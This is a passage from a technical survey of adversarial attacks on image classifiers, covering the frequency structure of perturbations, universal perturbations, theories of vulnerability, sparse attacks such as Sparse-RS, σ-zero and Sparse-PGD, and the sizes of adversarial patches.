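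Liang and colleagues infer that measuring robust accuracy reliably requires solvers that cover as many patterns as possible. Since there may be infinitely many patterns, they suggest that a faithful value may be impossible to obtain, even in principle. That seems too pessimistic, because one successful perturbation of any pattern is enough to count an image as an error. The variety of patterns therefore matters only for images on which some solvers fail.

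They also suggest that adversarial training protects a model only against the patterns it was trained on, and that this is why robustness under one norm often fails to carry over to another. They did not test this by changing the pattern alone. Croce and Hein suspected a similar problem with training against L1 perturbations, which often produced models that looked robust but weren't. They thought the standard L1 version of PGD generates perturbations of nearly constant sparsity, so training never covers the rest of the allowed set. When they trained with L1-APGD, which varies the sparsity as it runs, the model kept 60.3% accuracy under a combination of several attacks at a budget of 12. They left open whether the varying sparsity was the reason.

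## What structure do dense perturbations have?

Dense perturbations differ from random noise, though they often look like television static when magnified. Computed perturbations cause errors at sizes where noise rarely does, and in some cases the same perturbation causes errors on many images. How easily an attacker can find such a perturbation depends on the model and on how many coordinates the attacker controls.

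### Coarse and fine patterns

The Fourier transform writes an image as a sum of wave patterns. Low-frequency waves vary slowly across the image and represent its broad areas of light and dark, while high-frequency waves represent texture and sharp edges. The transform of a perturbation gives its spectrum, the amount of change at each frequency. White noise has a flat spectrum, while photographs have most of their content at low frequencies.

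In *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019) added one wave pattern at a time to 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images. Each pattern had an L2 norm of 4, eight times the usual budget. A normally trained network was highly sensitive to all but the lowest frequencies. An adversarially trained network resisted high frequencies much better but did slightly worse at the lowest ones. On images with random noise containing only the very lowest frequencies, the normally trained network had less than half the error rate of the adversarially trained one.

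PGD perturbations showed the same contrast. Their spectrum was roughly flat for the normal network, but for the adversarially trained network it was skewed towards low frequencies and resembled the spectrum of natural images. White noise also has a flat spectrum, so frequency alone hardly distinguishes perturbations of the normal network from noise, although it shows much clearer structure in perturbations of the adversarially trained network.

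Several proposed defences compress or blur the input to remove high frequencies. Yin and colleagues argue that these defences cannot stop a determined attacker, who can search the low frequencies instead, where the normal network is also vulnerable.

The shift from high to low frequencies is partly specific to CIFAR-10. In *A Frequency Perspective of Adversarial Robustness*, Maiya, Ehrlich and colleagues (2021) measured which frequencies of a perturbation most affect a model's output. They found the same shift on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet and a reduced version of it, the most influential frequencies were already low to middling after normal training, and adversarial training only concentrated them further. When they removed 90% of the lowest quarter of frequencies from the training images, accuracy fell by about 2% on CIFAR-10 and about 35% on ImageNet, so fine detail is much more useful to models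 trained on CIFAR-10's small images. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) also reports that a standard ImageNet model relies less on high frequencies than its CIFAR-10 counterpart.

The harmful frequencies also depend on the network's architecture and training. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Intriguing Frequency Interpretation of Adversarial Robustness for CNNs and ViTs*, removed all but the low frequencies from finished adversarial examples, then restored the higher ones step by step. On convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10, accuracy rose to about 40%, then fell to zero as the middle and high frequencies returned. On vision transformers and adversarially trained networks, the low and middle frequencies already reduced accuracy.

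Chen and colleagues suggest filtering as a remedy for convolutional networks, but their attacks did not account for the filter, and accuracy still peaked at about 40%. Attacks limited to either low or high frequencies can succeed. On models that take both images and text, *Same Answer, Different Representations* (2026) reports that PGD at 8/255 succeeded on 79% of 400 samples when limited to low frequencies and on 82% when limited to high ones.

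In *Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2026) tested whether relying on certain frequencies makes a model robust. They studied networks whose internal representations they had trained to resemble human brain activity. Across these networks and their controls, robustness had a rank correlation of 0.98 with the share of perturbation power in one middle band. But when they trained new networks to rely on that band, by scrambling the other frequencies in 30% or 50% of the training images, robustness fell. Training for low frequencies gave modest gains at best, despite a much larger shift in the spectrum. In these networks, the spectrum looks more like a by-product of robustness than its cause.

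### One perturbation for many images

PGD computes a new perturbation for each image, but an attacker can often reuse one. *Universal adversarial perturbations* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues, 2016) constructs single perturbations that change a network's answer on most natural images. The algorithm goes through a set of training images, updating a perturbation v. Whenever v doesn't change the network's answer on an image, the algorithm computes the smallest extra change that pushes the image across the decision boundary, adds it to v, and scales or clips v back to the norm budget. It repeats the pass until v works on enough of the images.

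According to the survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018), perturbations limited to 4% of the images' norm changed the answer on about 80% or more of images. About 2,000 training images were enough to compute a perturbation that changed the answer on 50%. Later methods needed fewer. *A Method for Computing Class-wise Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (2019) mentions one that uses 64 images and introduces another that uses none to compute a perturbation against a chosen class.

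Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues infer that the decision boundaries near different images have correlated shapes, so the same direction crosses many of them. Otherwise, a sum of corrections for 2,000 images would have little effect on a new image. The perturbations also worked on other networks, which suggests that different networks share some of these directions. *X-Transfer Attacks* (2025) extends the result to CLIP, a family of models that match images with text. It computes each universal perturbation on a changing selection of models, and the perturbations also work on new data, models and tasks.

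### How much freedom an attacker needs

An attacker who controls only some of the coordinates, chosen at random, can still do a lot of damage. Godfrey, Kvinge and colleagues (2023), in *How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?*, drew a fresh random set of coordinates for each image and let PGD change only those. They attacked normally trained networks on handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, where an input has 150,528 coordinates. If s is the share of coordinates that the attacker may change, the success rate depended almost entirely on one quantity,

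ε · s^(1/q),

where q is the dual exponent from the linear argument, 1 for L-infinity and 2 for L2. With a tenth of the coordinates, an L-infinity attacker needs ten times the budget to do equally well, while an L2 attacker needs only about 3.2 times.

The formula follows from the largest increase that a perturbation of a given norm can produce in a linear score. For L-infinity perturbations, this increase is proportional to the L1 norm of the weights on the free coordinates, and a random tenth of the coordinates has, on average, a tenth of the total L1 norm. For L2 perturbations, it is proportional to the L2 norm, and a random tenth has about √0.1, or 32%, of the total. For L1 perturbations, the exponent 1/q is zero, so the number of free coordinates would not matter. That can't be right for small sets, because a few random coordinates will probably miss the largest weights, and the L1 experiments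 did deviate from the formula.

Success dropped sharply only once the attacker controlled less than about 10% of the coordinates. A larger budget lowers this threshold, because success depends on the product of the budget and the share of coordinates controlled. Godfrey and colleagues also chose their coordinates blindly, and an attacker who picks good ones needs fewer.

*The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (2017) uses "dimension" in another sense, to mean the number of mutually perpendicular directions that all succeed for the same image. Suppose the loss is linear and a perturbation succeeds if it achieves at least a share α of the largest loss increase possible within the L2 budget. By Pythagoras, the squared shares of perpendicular directions add up to at most 1, so at most 1/α² directions can succeed. If a tenth of the maximum increase is enough, up to 100 can succeed.

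### How rare successful directions are

Robust accuracy depends only on whether an attack finds an error, so an image with one harmful perturbation counts the same as an image with billions. In *How Many Perturbations Break This Model?*, Olivier and Raj (2023) propose a measure of this difference called adversarial sparsity, which is high when successful perturbations are rare within the allowed set. The term does not refer to changing few pixels.

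For L-infinity, the procedure uses only the corners of the box, where every coordinate has changed by plus or minus ε. It picks the signs at random and puts the coordinates in a random order, then PGD sets new signs for the first m. A binary search finds the smallest m at which PGD succeeds, and the result is an average over 100 random starts. For L2, the procedure picks a random direction and measures how far the attack must turn away from it to succeed. Both versions use only images on which the model is vulnerable.

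An undefended ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 had an L-infinity sparsity of 56.8, so PGD needed to control fewer than 2% of the 3,072 signs. Adversarial training raised the sparsity to 277. The L2 angle rose from 0.180 to 0.553 radians, or from about 10 to 32 degrees. Adversarial training therefore removed many perturbations even around images where some remained.

These numbers imply that successful corners are extremely rare. Olivier and Raj show that if successful corners were scattered at random, the sparsity would be roughly the number of coordinates minus log₂ of the number of successful corners. A sparsity of 57 would then mean that about one corner in 2⁵⁷, or 10¹⁷, succeeds, and a sparsity of 277 would mean about one in 10⁸³. Real perturbations form clusters, so these figures are illustrations rather than estimates. They do explain how following the gradient can easily find a perturbation that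 random guessing would almost never find.

A model with higher robust accuracy can also have lower sparsity. One model with a robust accuracy of 65.8% had a sparsity of 202, while another with 47.2% had 277. Olivier and Raj suggest that better training first fixes the images that had few harmful perturbations, which leaves the images with the most in the average. JPEG compression, a defence with a robust accuracy of zero, raised L-infinity sparsity from 56.8 to 80.9 but slightly lowered L2 sparsity. It seems to remove some L-infinity perturbations without making any image safe.

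Rossolini (2026), in *How Worst-Case Are Adversarial Attacks?*, mixes a successful perturbation with noise. The mixture is κv + z, rescaled to the size of the original perturbation, where v is the perturbation's direction as a unit vector and z is a vector of independent standard normal values. At κ = 0 the result is approximately uniform noise (exactly uniform for L2), and as κ grows it approaches the original perturbation. Rossolini measures the risk at each κ as the error rate over 256 samples per image, averaged over the test images.

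The length of z is close to √D, where D is the number of coordinates, so the attack's direction dominates only once κ exceeds √D. Rossolini uses κ equal to the fourth root of D, about 19 on ImageNet and 7 on CIFAR-10, as a reference point still close to noise. At that value on ImageNet, the mixture is still about 87 degrees from the attack. The table gives results for undefended networks at an L-infinity budget of 8/255.

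| Network and attack | Attack success rate | Error rate at the reference κ | κ needed for 25% errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet ResNet-50, FGSM | 90.9% | 14.4% | 33 |
| ImageNet ResNet-50, PGD with 20 steps | 100% | 3.1% | 165 |
| CIFAR-10 ResNet-32, FGSM | 73.7% | 10% | 17 |
| CIFAR-10 ResNet-32, PGD with 20 steps | 100% | 3.2% | 44 |

PGD finds more errors than FGSM, but its perturbations survive much less noise. Rossolini also designed an attack that averages gradients over noisy versions of the current perturbation. On the ImageNet network, this attack reached 17.8% at the reference κ, still far below its 99.5% success rate.

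Part of this gap comes from measuring size by the largest change. Among 150,528 normal values, the largest is usually more than four times the standard deviation. Rescaled noise therefore changes a typical coordinate by less than a quarter of the limit, while PGD pushes most coordinates close to it. The L2 experiments are a fairer comparison because noise and attack have the same Euclidean length. With an L2 budget of 2, PGD succeeded on every ImageNet image, but the error rate at the reference κ was only 6.9%. So a successful attack is poor evidence that a model will fail under random noise.

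### Why perturbations work

Goodfellow and colleagues' linear explanation accounts well for the results on dimension and rarity. Random noise changes a linear score little, while an attacker who controls even a modest share of the coordinates can add up many small gains. Godfrey and colleagues see their formula as support for this explanation. But linearity alone does not explain why a network has these particular weights, or why the same perturbation works on different images and networks.

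In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) proposed that training data contain patterns that predict the label but that a small perturbation can reverse, and that a network trained only for accuracy has no reason to ignore them. They perturbed images towards randomly chosen wrong labels, gave them those labels and trained a new network on the result. The labels looked wrong to a person, yet the new network classified ordinary test images far better than chance, so the perturbations must have contained real information about the classes. If this account is right, networks trained on similar data should share weaknesses, and those weaknesses should depend on the data, as the frequency results suggest. Yin and colleagues found a further hint of such patterns when they trained ImageNet models on images containing only high frequencies. People can see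 almost nothing in these images, but the models' accuracy still exceeded 50%.

A more recent proposal attributes adversarial vulnerability to superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions. The features therefore overlap, so activating one partly activates others, and an attacker can add up many of these small overlaps. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, predict that reducing superposition should increase robustness and that adversarial training should reduce superposition. Both predictions held in their toy models. In a ResNet-18 they tested only the effect of adversarial training, so the evidence that superposition causes the vulnerability in realistic networks is still limited. The proposal is compatible with Ilyas and colleagues' explanation, since the overlapping features may themselves be predictive.

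Other researchers start from the shape of the data. Natural images vary in far fewer ways than they have coordinates, so they may lie near a lower-dimensional surface, or manifold. Training gives a network little information about what to do off this surface. In *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples*, Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2018) predict that perturbations will mostly point away from the surface, and that vulnerability will grow with the number of directions leading off it. Olivier and Raj note that Ilyas and colleagues' findings challenge explanations that treat perturbations as mere artefacts. But a perturbation could both leave the surface and carry predictive information.

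Some theorists argue that adversarial examples are inevitable because of concentration of measure, which describes where volume lies in high-dimensional spaces and is unrelated to how far a perturbation is concentrated in a few coordinates. On a sphere with thousands of dimensions, nearly all the surface is close to any given equator. Suppose inputs are spread evenly over a sphere of radius 1 in 3,072 dimensions and a classifier is wrong on 1% of it. Then at least 99% of points are within about 0.084 of an error, wherever the errors are. Training could avoid this only by making errors much rarer. But photographs are not spread evenly over anything like a sphere, and the bounds in *Are Adversarial Examples Inevitable?* (Shafahi et al., 2019) depend on how the data are distributed. The theory therefore proves inevitability for some idealised data, not for natural images. It also fits the measurements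 of Godfrey and colleagues less clearly than the linear argument does. They read the bound as implying no dependence on the number of free dimensions under L2 or L-infinity, but they do not call this a contradiction because the derivation relies on a series of inequalities.

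## How are sparse perturbations found?

A sparse attack has to choose which coordinates to change and what values to give them. Once the coordinates are fixed, PGD can find the values in the usual way, because each chosen coordinate can take any value in the pixel range regardless of the others. Choosing the coordinates is much harder, and sparse attacks differ mainly in how they do it.

Sparse attacks also differ in whether they count pixels or coordinates. A colour pixel has three coordinates, so an attacker who may change k pixels can do everything that an attacker with k coordinates can, and usually much more. On a CIFAR-10 network trained against L1 perturbations, *Sparse-RS* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) raised the error rate to 81.0% by changing 24 pixels, but only to 38.3% by changing 24 coordinates.

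### Why a limit on the count is hard

PGD works well on the L2 and L-infinity balls partly because they are convex. Limiting the number of changed coordinates gives a non-convex set, since the line between two allowed perturbations can leave the set. If only one of four coordinates may change, (0.3, 0, 0, 0) and (0, 0, −0.4, 0) are both allowed, but the point halfway between them, (0.15, 0, −0.2, 0), changes two. The allowed set consists of four lines that meet only at the original image, so an attack that stays within the set must return to the original image to move from one line to another.

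PGD can still run on such a set if the projection keeps the k largest changes and resets the rest to zero. This attack is called PGD₀. Suppose that k = 1, the current perturbation is (0.3, 0, 0, 0), and a gradient step of 0.1 then changes the third coordinate, giving (0.3, 0, −0.1, 0). The projection erases the new change because it is smaller than the old one. PGD₀ stays at the first coordinate however often it repeats this step. Zhong and Liu (2024) report in *Sparse-PGD* that PGD₀ is very likely to get trapped in local maxima.

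Trying every set of positions is infeasible, since there are about 5 × 10⁴¹ ways to pick 20 of the 1,024 pixels in a CIFAR-10 image. Finding the smallest number of coordinates that causes an error is NP-hard, as Cinà, Villani and colleagues (2024) note in *σ-zero*. The number of changed coordinates also has no useful gradient, because it stays constant as a nonzero change varies in size and jumps by one when an unchanged coordinate is first altered.

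An experiment by Zhong, Huang and Liu (2025), in *Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks Requires Loss Smoothing*, suggests that finding the right pixels to change is harder than finding the right values for them. They trained a CIFAR-10 network against a single-step sparse attack. A stronger combination of attacks then made it misclassify every test image by changing at most 20 pixels. The single-step perturbations did little damage, even when the researchers scaled them to various fractions of their full strength. Accuracy never fell below 69.1%, compared with 77.5% on unaltered images. The strong attacks had changed very different pixels, so the single-step attack had mostly selected the wrong ones.

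### Saliency maps, one pixel and SparseFool

In 2016 Papernot and colleagues introduced an attack based on saliency maps. It uses the network's derivatives to rank coordinates by how strongly each one pushes the output towards another label, then changes the highest-ranked ones. In an example from *One Pixel Attack for Fooling Deep Neural Networks* (Su, Vargas and Sakurai, 2017), this method altered about 4% of the pixels, enough for a person to notice.

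Su and colleagues changed only a single pixel, or up to three coordinates. Their attacker sees only the probabilities that the network gives to each label. They search with differential evolution, which keeps a population of 400 candidates, each specifying a pixel's position and its new red, green and blue values. Every round creates 400 new candidates, each by combining three existing ones picked at random. A new candidate replaces its parent if it brings the attacker closer to the goal. The search runs for up to 100 rounds, so one attack may evaluate the network about 40,000 times.

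The best-known success rates for one-pixel attacks come from Kaggle's version of the CIFAR-10 test set. In tests on three undefended networks, with 500 images each, altering one pixel changed the classification of 63.5% to 72.9% of the images. Each image was attacked nine times, once for each wrong label, and counted as a success if any attack worked. Kaggle's set includes rotated, blurred and otherwise damaged images, which may be easier to attack. On the original CIFAR-10 test set, in a more restricted setting, the rates were 22.6% to 35.2%. On ImageNet, altering one pixel changed the classification by AlexNet, a network from 2012, on 16.0% of images, and the average probability of the wrong label was 22.9%.

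Later success rates are not always comparable with earlier ones. *Understanding the One-Pixel Attack* (2019), for instance, reuses the same search settings but counts successes only on images that the network had classified correctly. *A Comprehensive Review of One-Pixel Attack* (Morshed, Islam and colleagues, 2026) examined 32 studies published up to February 2026 and found that differential evolution still dominates this line of work, much of it on small and narrow data sets.

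SparseFool, which Modas, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard introduced in 2018, uses gradients and treats the decision boundary near the image as flat. It changes the most useful coordinates until the image crosses the boundary. It is fast, but it does not limit how many coordinates it changes. With a limit of 50 coordinates on ImageNet, Croce and colleagues found that a VGG-16 network had an error rate of only 43.6% under SparseFool, including images the network misclassified without any attack.

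### L1-APGD

Limiting the number of changes directly is difficult, so some attacks limit the sum of their absolute sizes (the L1 norm) instead. The L1 ball is convex, and the best perturbation within it is sparse if the score is linear. However, earlier L1 versions of PGD were weaker than other L1 attacks. Croce and Hein attributed this partly to the projection step, which L1-APGD corrects.

The earlier versions first projected onto the L1 ball and then clipped the result to the pixel range. Suppose the image is (0.20, 0.50, 0.70, 0.99), the L1 budget is 0.9, and a gradient step has produced the perturbation (1.2, −0.3, 0, 0). Projecting onto the L1 ball shrinks each change by the same amount, stopping at zero, until the total fits, which gives (0.9, 0, 0, 0). But the first coordinate can rise by only 0.8, so clipping reduces the perturbation to (0.8, 0, 0, 0). This leaves 0.1 of the budget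 unused, which could have kept part of the second coordinate's change.

L1-APGD projects onto the ball and the pixel range together. If uᵢ is the value of coordinate i after the gradient step and rᵢ is the room it has to move in that direction, the projected change has the size

|δᵢ| = max(0, min(|uᵢ − xᵢ| − λ, rᵢ)).

The same λ applies to every coordinate, and the algorithm picks the value at which the sizes of the changes add up to ε. If they total at most ε after being clipped to the pixel range, λ is zero. In the example, λ is 0.2 and the result is (0.8, −0.1, 0, 0), which uses the whole budget. Sorting the coordinates is the slowest part of the calculation, so the exact projection takes about as long as the approximate one.

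L1-APGD also varies how many coordinates each step changes. It starts with a fifth of them, or 614 on CIFAR-10, to explore quickly. After every 4% of the run, it resets this number to two thirds of the number of coordinates changed in the best perturbation so far. If the number has stopped falling, it shortens the steps. Otherwise, it returns to the full step length and restarts from the best point. The stronger version uses three times the L1 budget for the first 30% of the run and twice the budget for the next 30%, so that the last 40%, which uses the real budget, starts from a promising region.

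On 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, Croce and Hein attacked an L2-trained network that was 91.5% accurate on unaltered images. With an L1 budget of 12 and 100 iterations, L1-APGD reduced its accuracy to 30.2%, an attack success rate of 67%. SLIDE, the earlier L1 version of PGD by Tramèr and Boneh, reduced it to 35.1%. The test did not limit how many pixels could be changed, so these results don't correspond to a particular pixel count.

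### An L1 limit does not keep the count low

An L1 budget of 12 lets an attacker change all 3,072 coordinates of a CIFAR-10 image by 1/256 each, just under one brightness step. Spreading the budget this way would be a poor use of it if the network's score were linear, but the score is not linear. Zhong and colleagues cite a study in which AutoAttack's L1 version, which includes L1-APGD, found non-sparse perturbations that SLIDE had missed.

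Minimising the total size of a perturbation can give a very different result from minimising the number of coordinates it changes. Cinà and colleagues compared σ-zero, which minimises the number of changed coordinates, with EAD, an older attack that minimises a mixture of L1 and L2 size. Both eventually succeeded on every image against an L1-trained CIFAR-10 network, but the median perturbation changed 32 coordinates with σ-zero and 800 with EAD. Many of those 800 changes may be tiny, but the perturbation would still exceed a test's limit of 50 coordinates.

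Limiting the number of changed pixels does not keep the total change small either. Twenty pixels have 60 coordinates, and if each changed by its full range of 1, the L1 size would be 60, five times the usual budget of 12. Sparse attacks that limit the number of changed pixels therefore need their own algorithms.

### Sparse-RS

Sparse-RS searches at random and uses no gradients. The attacker needs only the network's scores, and every candidate is within the limit from the start, so there is nothing to project. For a limit of k pixels, it works as follows:

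1. Pick k pixels at random and set each one's red, green and blue values to 0 or 1 at random.
2. Restore some of these pixels to their original colours and pick the same number of new ones, again with random extreme colours.
3. Keep the new version if it reduces the correct label's lead over the highest-scoring wrong label. Otherwise go back to the previous version.
4. Repeat the second and third steps until the network errs or the allowed number of queries runs out.

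Sparse-RS exchanges fewer pixels per round as the run progresses, much as a gradient method shortens its steps. It treats each colour value as a separate pixel when counting coordinates rather than pixels. The same scheme can place patches or frames.

It may seem surprising that blind search can cope with so many combinations, but an attack does not need the best one. Croce and colleagues analysed a linear score on inputs whose coordinates are all 0 or 1, with the search exchanging one coordinate at a time. The expected number of queries until all k changes are among the m most effective of d coordinates is below

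(d − k) · k · (ln k + 2) / (m − k).

For an input with as many coordinates as an ImageNet image, fewer than 4,500 queries are enough on average to place 50 changes among the best 10,000 coordinates, whereas estimating every weight separately would take about 150,000 queries. Real networks are not linear, so the formula explains why the search can be efficient but does not predict how many queries it will need.

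In their main test, Croce and colleagues ran Sparse-RS on 500 ImageNet images and two undefended networks, with up to 10,000 queries per image. Changing 50 pixels, about 0.1% of the image, gave an error rate of 98.2% on VGG-16 and 95.8% on ResNet-50. PGD₀, which uses gradients, reached 87.0% and 81.2%. With 50 coordinates instead of 50 pixels, Sparse-RS reached 92.8% and 88.8%, slightly ahead of the best gradient-based attack in the comparison. All these rates include images that the networks misclassified without an attack. With 150 pixels, Sparse-RS succeeded on every image that VGG-16 had classified correctly, after a median of 25 queries.

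### σ-zero

Sparse-RS needs a limit in advance. σ-zero is a minimum-norm attack, so it looks for the fewest coordinates that cause an error, and it uses gradients. To make this possible, Cinà and colleagues replace the count with a smooth approximation,

‖δ‖₀ ≈ Σ δᵢ² / (δᵢ² + σ), with σ = 0.001.

An unchanged coordinate adds 0 to this sum, a change of 0.01 adds 0.09, and a change of 0.3 adds 0.99. The perturbation (0.3, 0, −0.4, 0) therefore has an approximate count of 1.98 instead of 2. Unlike the true count, the sum falls a little whenever a change shrinks, so gradient descent on it can make the perturbation sparser.

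The attack minimises this sum, divided by the number of coordinates, plus a loss that is at least 1 while the network classifies the input correctly and 0 once it misclassifies it. Until the network misclassifies the input, the attack therefore works mostly towards causing an error. After that, it only has to reduce the sum.

When Cinà and colleagues used the approximation by itself, the attack changed every coordinate slightly. σ-zero therefore resets all changes below a threshold to zero after each step. The threshold starts at 0.3. It rises while the current perturbation causes an error, which removes more small changes, and falls while it does not, which allows smaller changes to remain. The attack returns the successful perturbation that changes the fewest coordinates.

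On 1,000 ImageNet images and an undefended ResNet-18, σ-zero's median perturbation changed 5 of the 150,528 coordinates. With a limit of 50 coordinates, its success rate was 95.9%. Both figures count images the network already got wrong as successes of size zero, which makes the attack look more effective. The closest competitor, a version of the Brendel & Bethge attack that starts from an image the network already misclassifies, had a median of 7 when counted the same way. It took 232 seconds per image, compared with 1.2 for σ-zero.

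### Sparse-PGD and its ensemble

Sparse-PGD returns to a fixed limit and tackles the trap that holds PGD₀ in place. It writes the perturbation as a product,

δ = p ⊙ m,

where p contains a possible colour change for every pixel and m is a mask with a 1 for each pixel that changes and a 0 for each that doesn't. The symbol ⊙ means that the method multiplies the two entry by entry.

The colour changes in p have no limit except the pixel range, so Sparse-PGD updates them with the sign of the gradient, as in L-infinity PGD. A mask of zeros and ones has no useful gradient, so Sparse-PGD gives each pixel a hidden score that can take any value and switches on the k pixels with the highest scores. Gradient steps raise and lower the scores, so a pixel outside the mask can gain a little in each round until it overtakes one inside. PGD₀ would discard these gains after every round. If the mask stays the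 same for three rounds without success, Sparse-PGD draws new random scores.

The attack has two versions. One updates the colours of only the pixels in the current mask, which refines the present choice. The other also updates pixels outside the mask, so that they already have useful colours when they enter it. Zhong and Liu found that each version succeeds on some images where the other fails. They combined both with Sparse-RS in an ensemble called Sparse-AutoAttack, which runs each attack for up to 10,000 iterations and tries the next one only on images where the earlier attacks failed.

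On the whole CIFAR-10 test set, the better version of Sparse-PGD lowered the accuracy of an L2-trained ResNet-18 from 89.8% to 5.8% when allowed to change 20 pixels per image. Sparse-RS lowered it to 10.5%, PGD₀ to 17.2% and SparseFool to 55.0%. With 15 pixels, Sparse-RS and both versions of Sparse-PGD each reduced the accuracy of an undefended ResNet-18 to zero.

### Rows, blocks and other groups

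A count of changed pixels does not measure how they are arranged. To control the arrangement, one can divide the image into groups, such as rows, columns or square blocks, and limit how many groups change. The group L0 size of a perturbation is the smallest number of groups that together cover all its changed pixels. The attacker may change every pixel in a chosen group.

Sparse-PGD needs only one modification for this. The hidden scores and the mask now refer to groups, and the algorithm stamps the group's shape, such as a row, square, star or letter, onto the pixel mask at each selected position. Where groups can overlap, the number of stamps may be higher than the group L0 size. For example, two stamps of length three can cover a strip of five pixels, but the mask might use three stamps. For up to five small square blocks, Zhong and Liu found that the number of stamps and the group L0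 size differed by less than 5% on average.

Grouping restricts the attacker, since one row of 224 pixels is only one of many possible sets of 224 pixels. On ImageNet-100, the ensemble reduced the accuracy of an undefended ResNet-34 from 83.0% to 5.2% by changing one row, and to zero by changing 200 scattered pixels. The difference was much larger on YOLOv8, a network that finds objects in photographs. Sparse-PGD cut its detection score from 55.1 to 15.5 with 1,600 scattered pixels, but only to 40.1 with 100 blocks of 4 by 4 pixels. Zhong and Liu point out that scattered pixels can reach several objects at once.

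An attack can also restrict its changes to a group of pixels and cap the size of each change. Zhong and Liu let the ensemble place one circular pattern of 208 pixels on each ImageNet-100 image. When no coordinate could change by more than 8/255, the usual L-infinity budget, the undefended network's accuracy fell to 44.2%. With a cap of 64/255, it fell to 8.8%.

### When random search beats gradients

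Gradient-based attacks usually need fewer steps, and their advantage tends to grow with the number of pixels to choose. On photographs of traffic signs, where the attacker could change 600 pixels, Sparse-RS reduced an undefended network's accuracy to 18.0% and Sparse-PGD reduced it to 0.3%. Cinà and colleagues compared attacks that could change the same number of coordinates, allowing 1,000 iterations for those that use gradients and 2,000 queries for Sparse-RS. With a limit of 100 coordinates, σ-zero succeeded on 99.7% of images against the undefended ImageNet ResNet-18, the better version of Sparse-PGD on 95.4% and Sparse-RS on 89.3%. σ-zero had the highest success rate in 17 of 18 such comparisons. But Sparse-RS had only a fifth of its usual 10,000 queries, so the test mainly shows which attack is best when time is short.

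With longer runs, the ranking depends on how the network was trained. The table shows Zhong and Liu's results on CIFAR-10 with 20 pixels. Each figure is the network's accuracy under attack, so a lower figure means a stronger attack. For Sparse-PGD, the table gives the result of the better of its two versions.

| Network | No attack | PGD₀ | Sparse-PGD | Sparse-RS | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
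| Undefended | 93.9% | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| L2-trained | 89.8% | 17.2% | 5.8% | 10.5% | 4.9% |
| L1-trained | 80.7% | 39.8% | 17.9% | 25.0% | 16.9% |
| Trained against PGD₀ | 90.0% | 61.1% | 27.3% | 4.9% | 4.5% |
| Trained against Sparse-PGD | 89.8% | 86.1% | 81.7% | 61.8% | 61.7% |

Sparse-PGD is stronger than random search on the L1-trained and L2-trained networks. Random search finds far more errors on both networks trained against sparse attacks, and Zhong and Liu report that it also does better on L-infinity-trained networks. They interpret random search's advantage as a sign of gradient masking, which they attribute to the shape of the allowed set, because the projection often moves the perturbation in a different direction from the gradient. The shape cannot be the whole explanation, since it is the same for every network in the table. The two networks trained against sparse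 attacks probably also learned to mislead the particular attacks used in their training.

L1 attacks can fail in the same way. Croce and Hein tested a defence that was already known to mask gradients and that classified 79.4% of unaltered images correctly. With an L1 budget of 12 and 100 iterations, L1-APGD reduced its accuracy to 41.4%, while two other gradient-based attacks left it above 74%. Square Attack, a random search, reduced it to 20.2% with 5,000 queries.

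The failure of a single sparse attack is therefore weak evidence of robustness, especially if the network was trained against that attack. Testing the PGD₀-trained network only with PGD₀ would give a robust accuracy of 61.1%, but the ensemble shows that the true figure is at most 4.5%. Published evaluations have made similar errors. The handwritten-digit classifiers ABS and Binary ABS had error rates of 31% and 23% under an earlier attack that changed up to 12 pixels. Croce and colleagues raised these to 55% and 51% with Sparse-RS, though on only 100 images. One CIFAR-10 defence had a published L1 robust accuracy of 81.2%, but Croce and Hein measured 15.1% with their own ensemble of L1 attacks. They had to retrain the network from the published code, so the two figures may not be for exactly the same model.

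Poorly chosen settings can distort a robustness estimate as much as a poorly chosen attack. On one network trained against sparse attacks, σ-zero found errors within 50 coordinates on only 15.9% of images with its default settings, but on 85.1% with a smoother count and a lower starting threshold. Even the ensemble can miss errors. Zhong and Liu note that Sparse-RS was still finding new errors after 10,000 iterations, so the 61.7% in the last row of the table is probably too high.

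## How do adversarial patches work, and how often do they succeed?

A patch attack may change only one connected region of an image, whereas a sparse attack may change pixels anywhere. The attacker may replace everything inside that region, and can print the patch and stick it on a real object. In digital tests, a patch covering 2% of the image can make an undefended model err every time. Patches on photographs of real road signs succeed much less often, partly because the attacker no longer controls the lighting.

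### The allowed set and its size

A mask m describes the region, with a 1 for each coordinate inside the patch and a 0 for each coordinate outside. If z holds the patch's content, the altered image is

x′ = (1 − m) ⊙ x + m ⊙ z,

and the perturbation is δ = m ⊙ (z − x). Outside the region δ is zero. Inside, the attacker may choose any valid colour. In the four-coordinate image (0.20, 0.50, 0.70, 0.99), a patch over the two middle coordinates with the content 1 and 0 gives (0.20, 1, 0, 0.99), so δ = (0, 0.50, −0.70, 0).

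As in a sparse attack, PGD can easily find the patch's content once its position is fixed. Choosing the position adds little difficulty because there are relatively few options. A 50 by 50 pixel square fits into a 224 by 224 image, the usual input size for ImageNet, in 175 × 175 = 30,625 positions, far fewer than the number of ways to choose even 20 pixels in a small CIFAR-10 image.

Such a square covers 2,500 of the 50,176 pixels, or about 5%. Its sizes are:

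- The L0 size is up to 7,500, out of 150,528 coordinates.
- The L2 size is 43.3 if every coordinate in the region changes by 0.5, and 86.6 if every one crosses its whole range.
- The L-infinity size is up to 1, about 64 times the usual ImageNet budget of 4/255.

No perturbation within that L-infinity budget can have an L2 size above 6.1. A patch fits the budget only if it changes no coordinate by more than 4/255, which would make it almost invisible. A clearly visible patch exceeds the budget, so an L-infinity test, even one with a certificate, does not directly measure whether the patch works.

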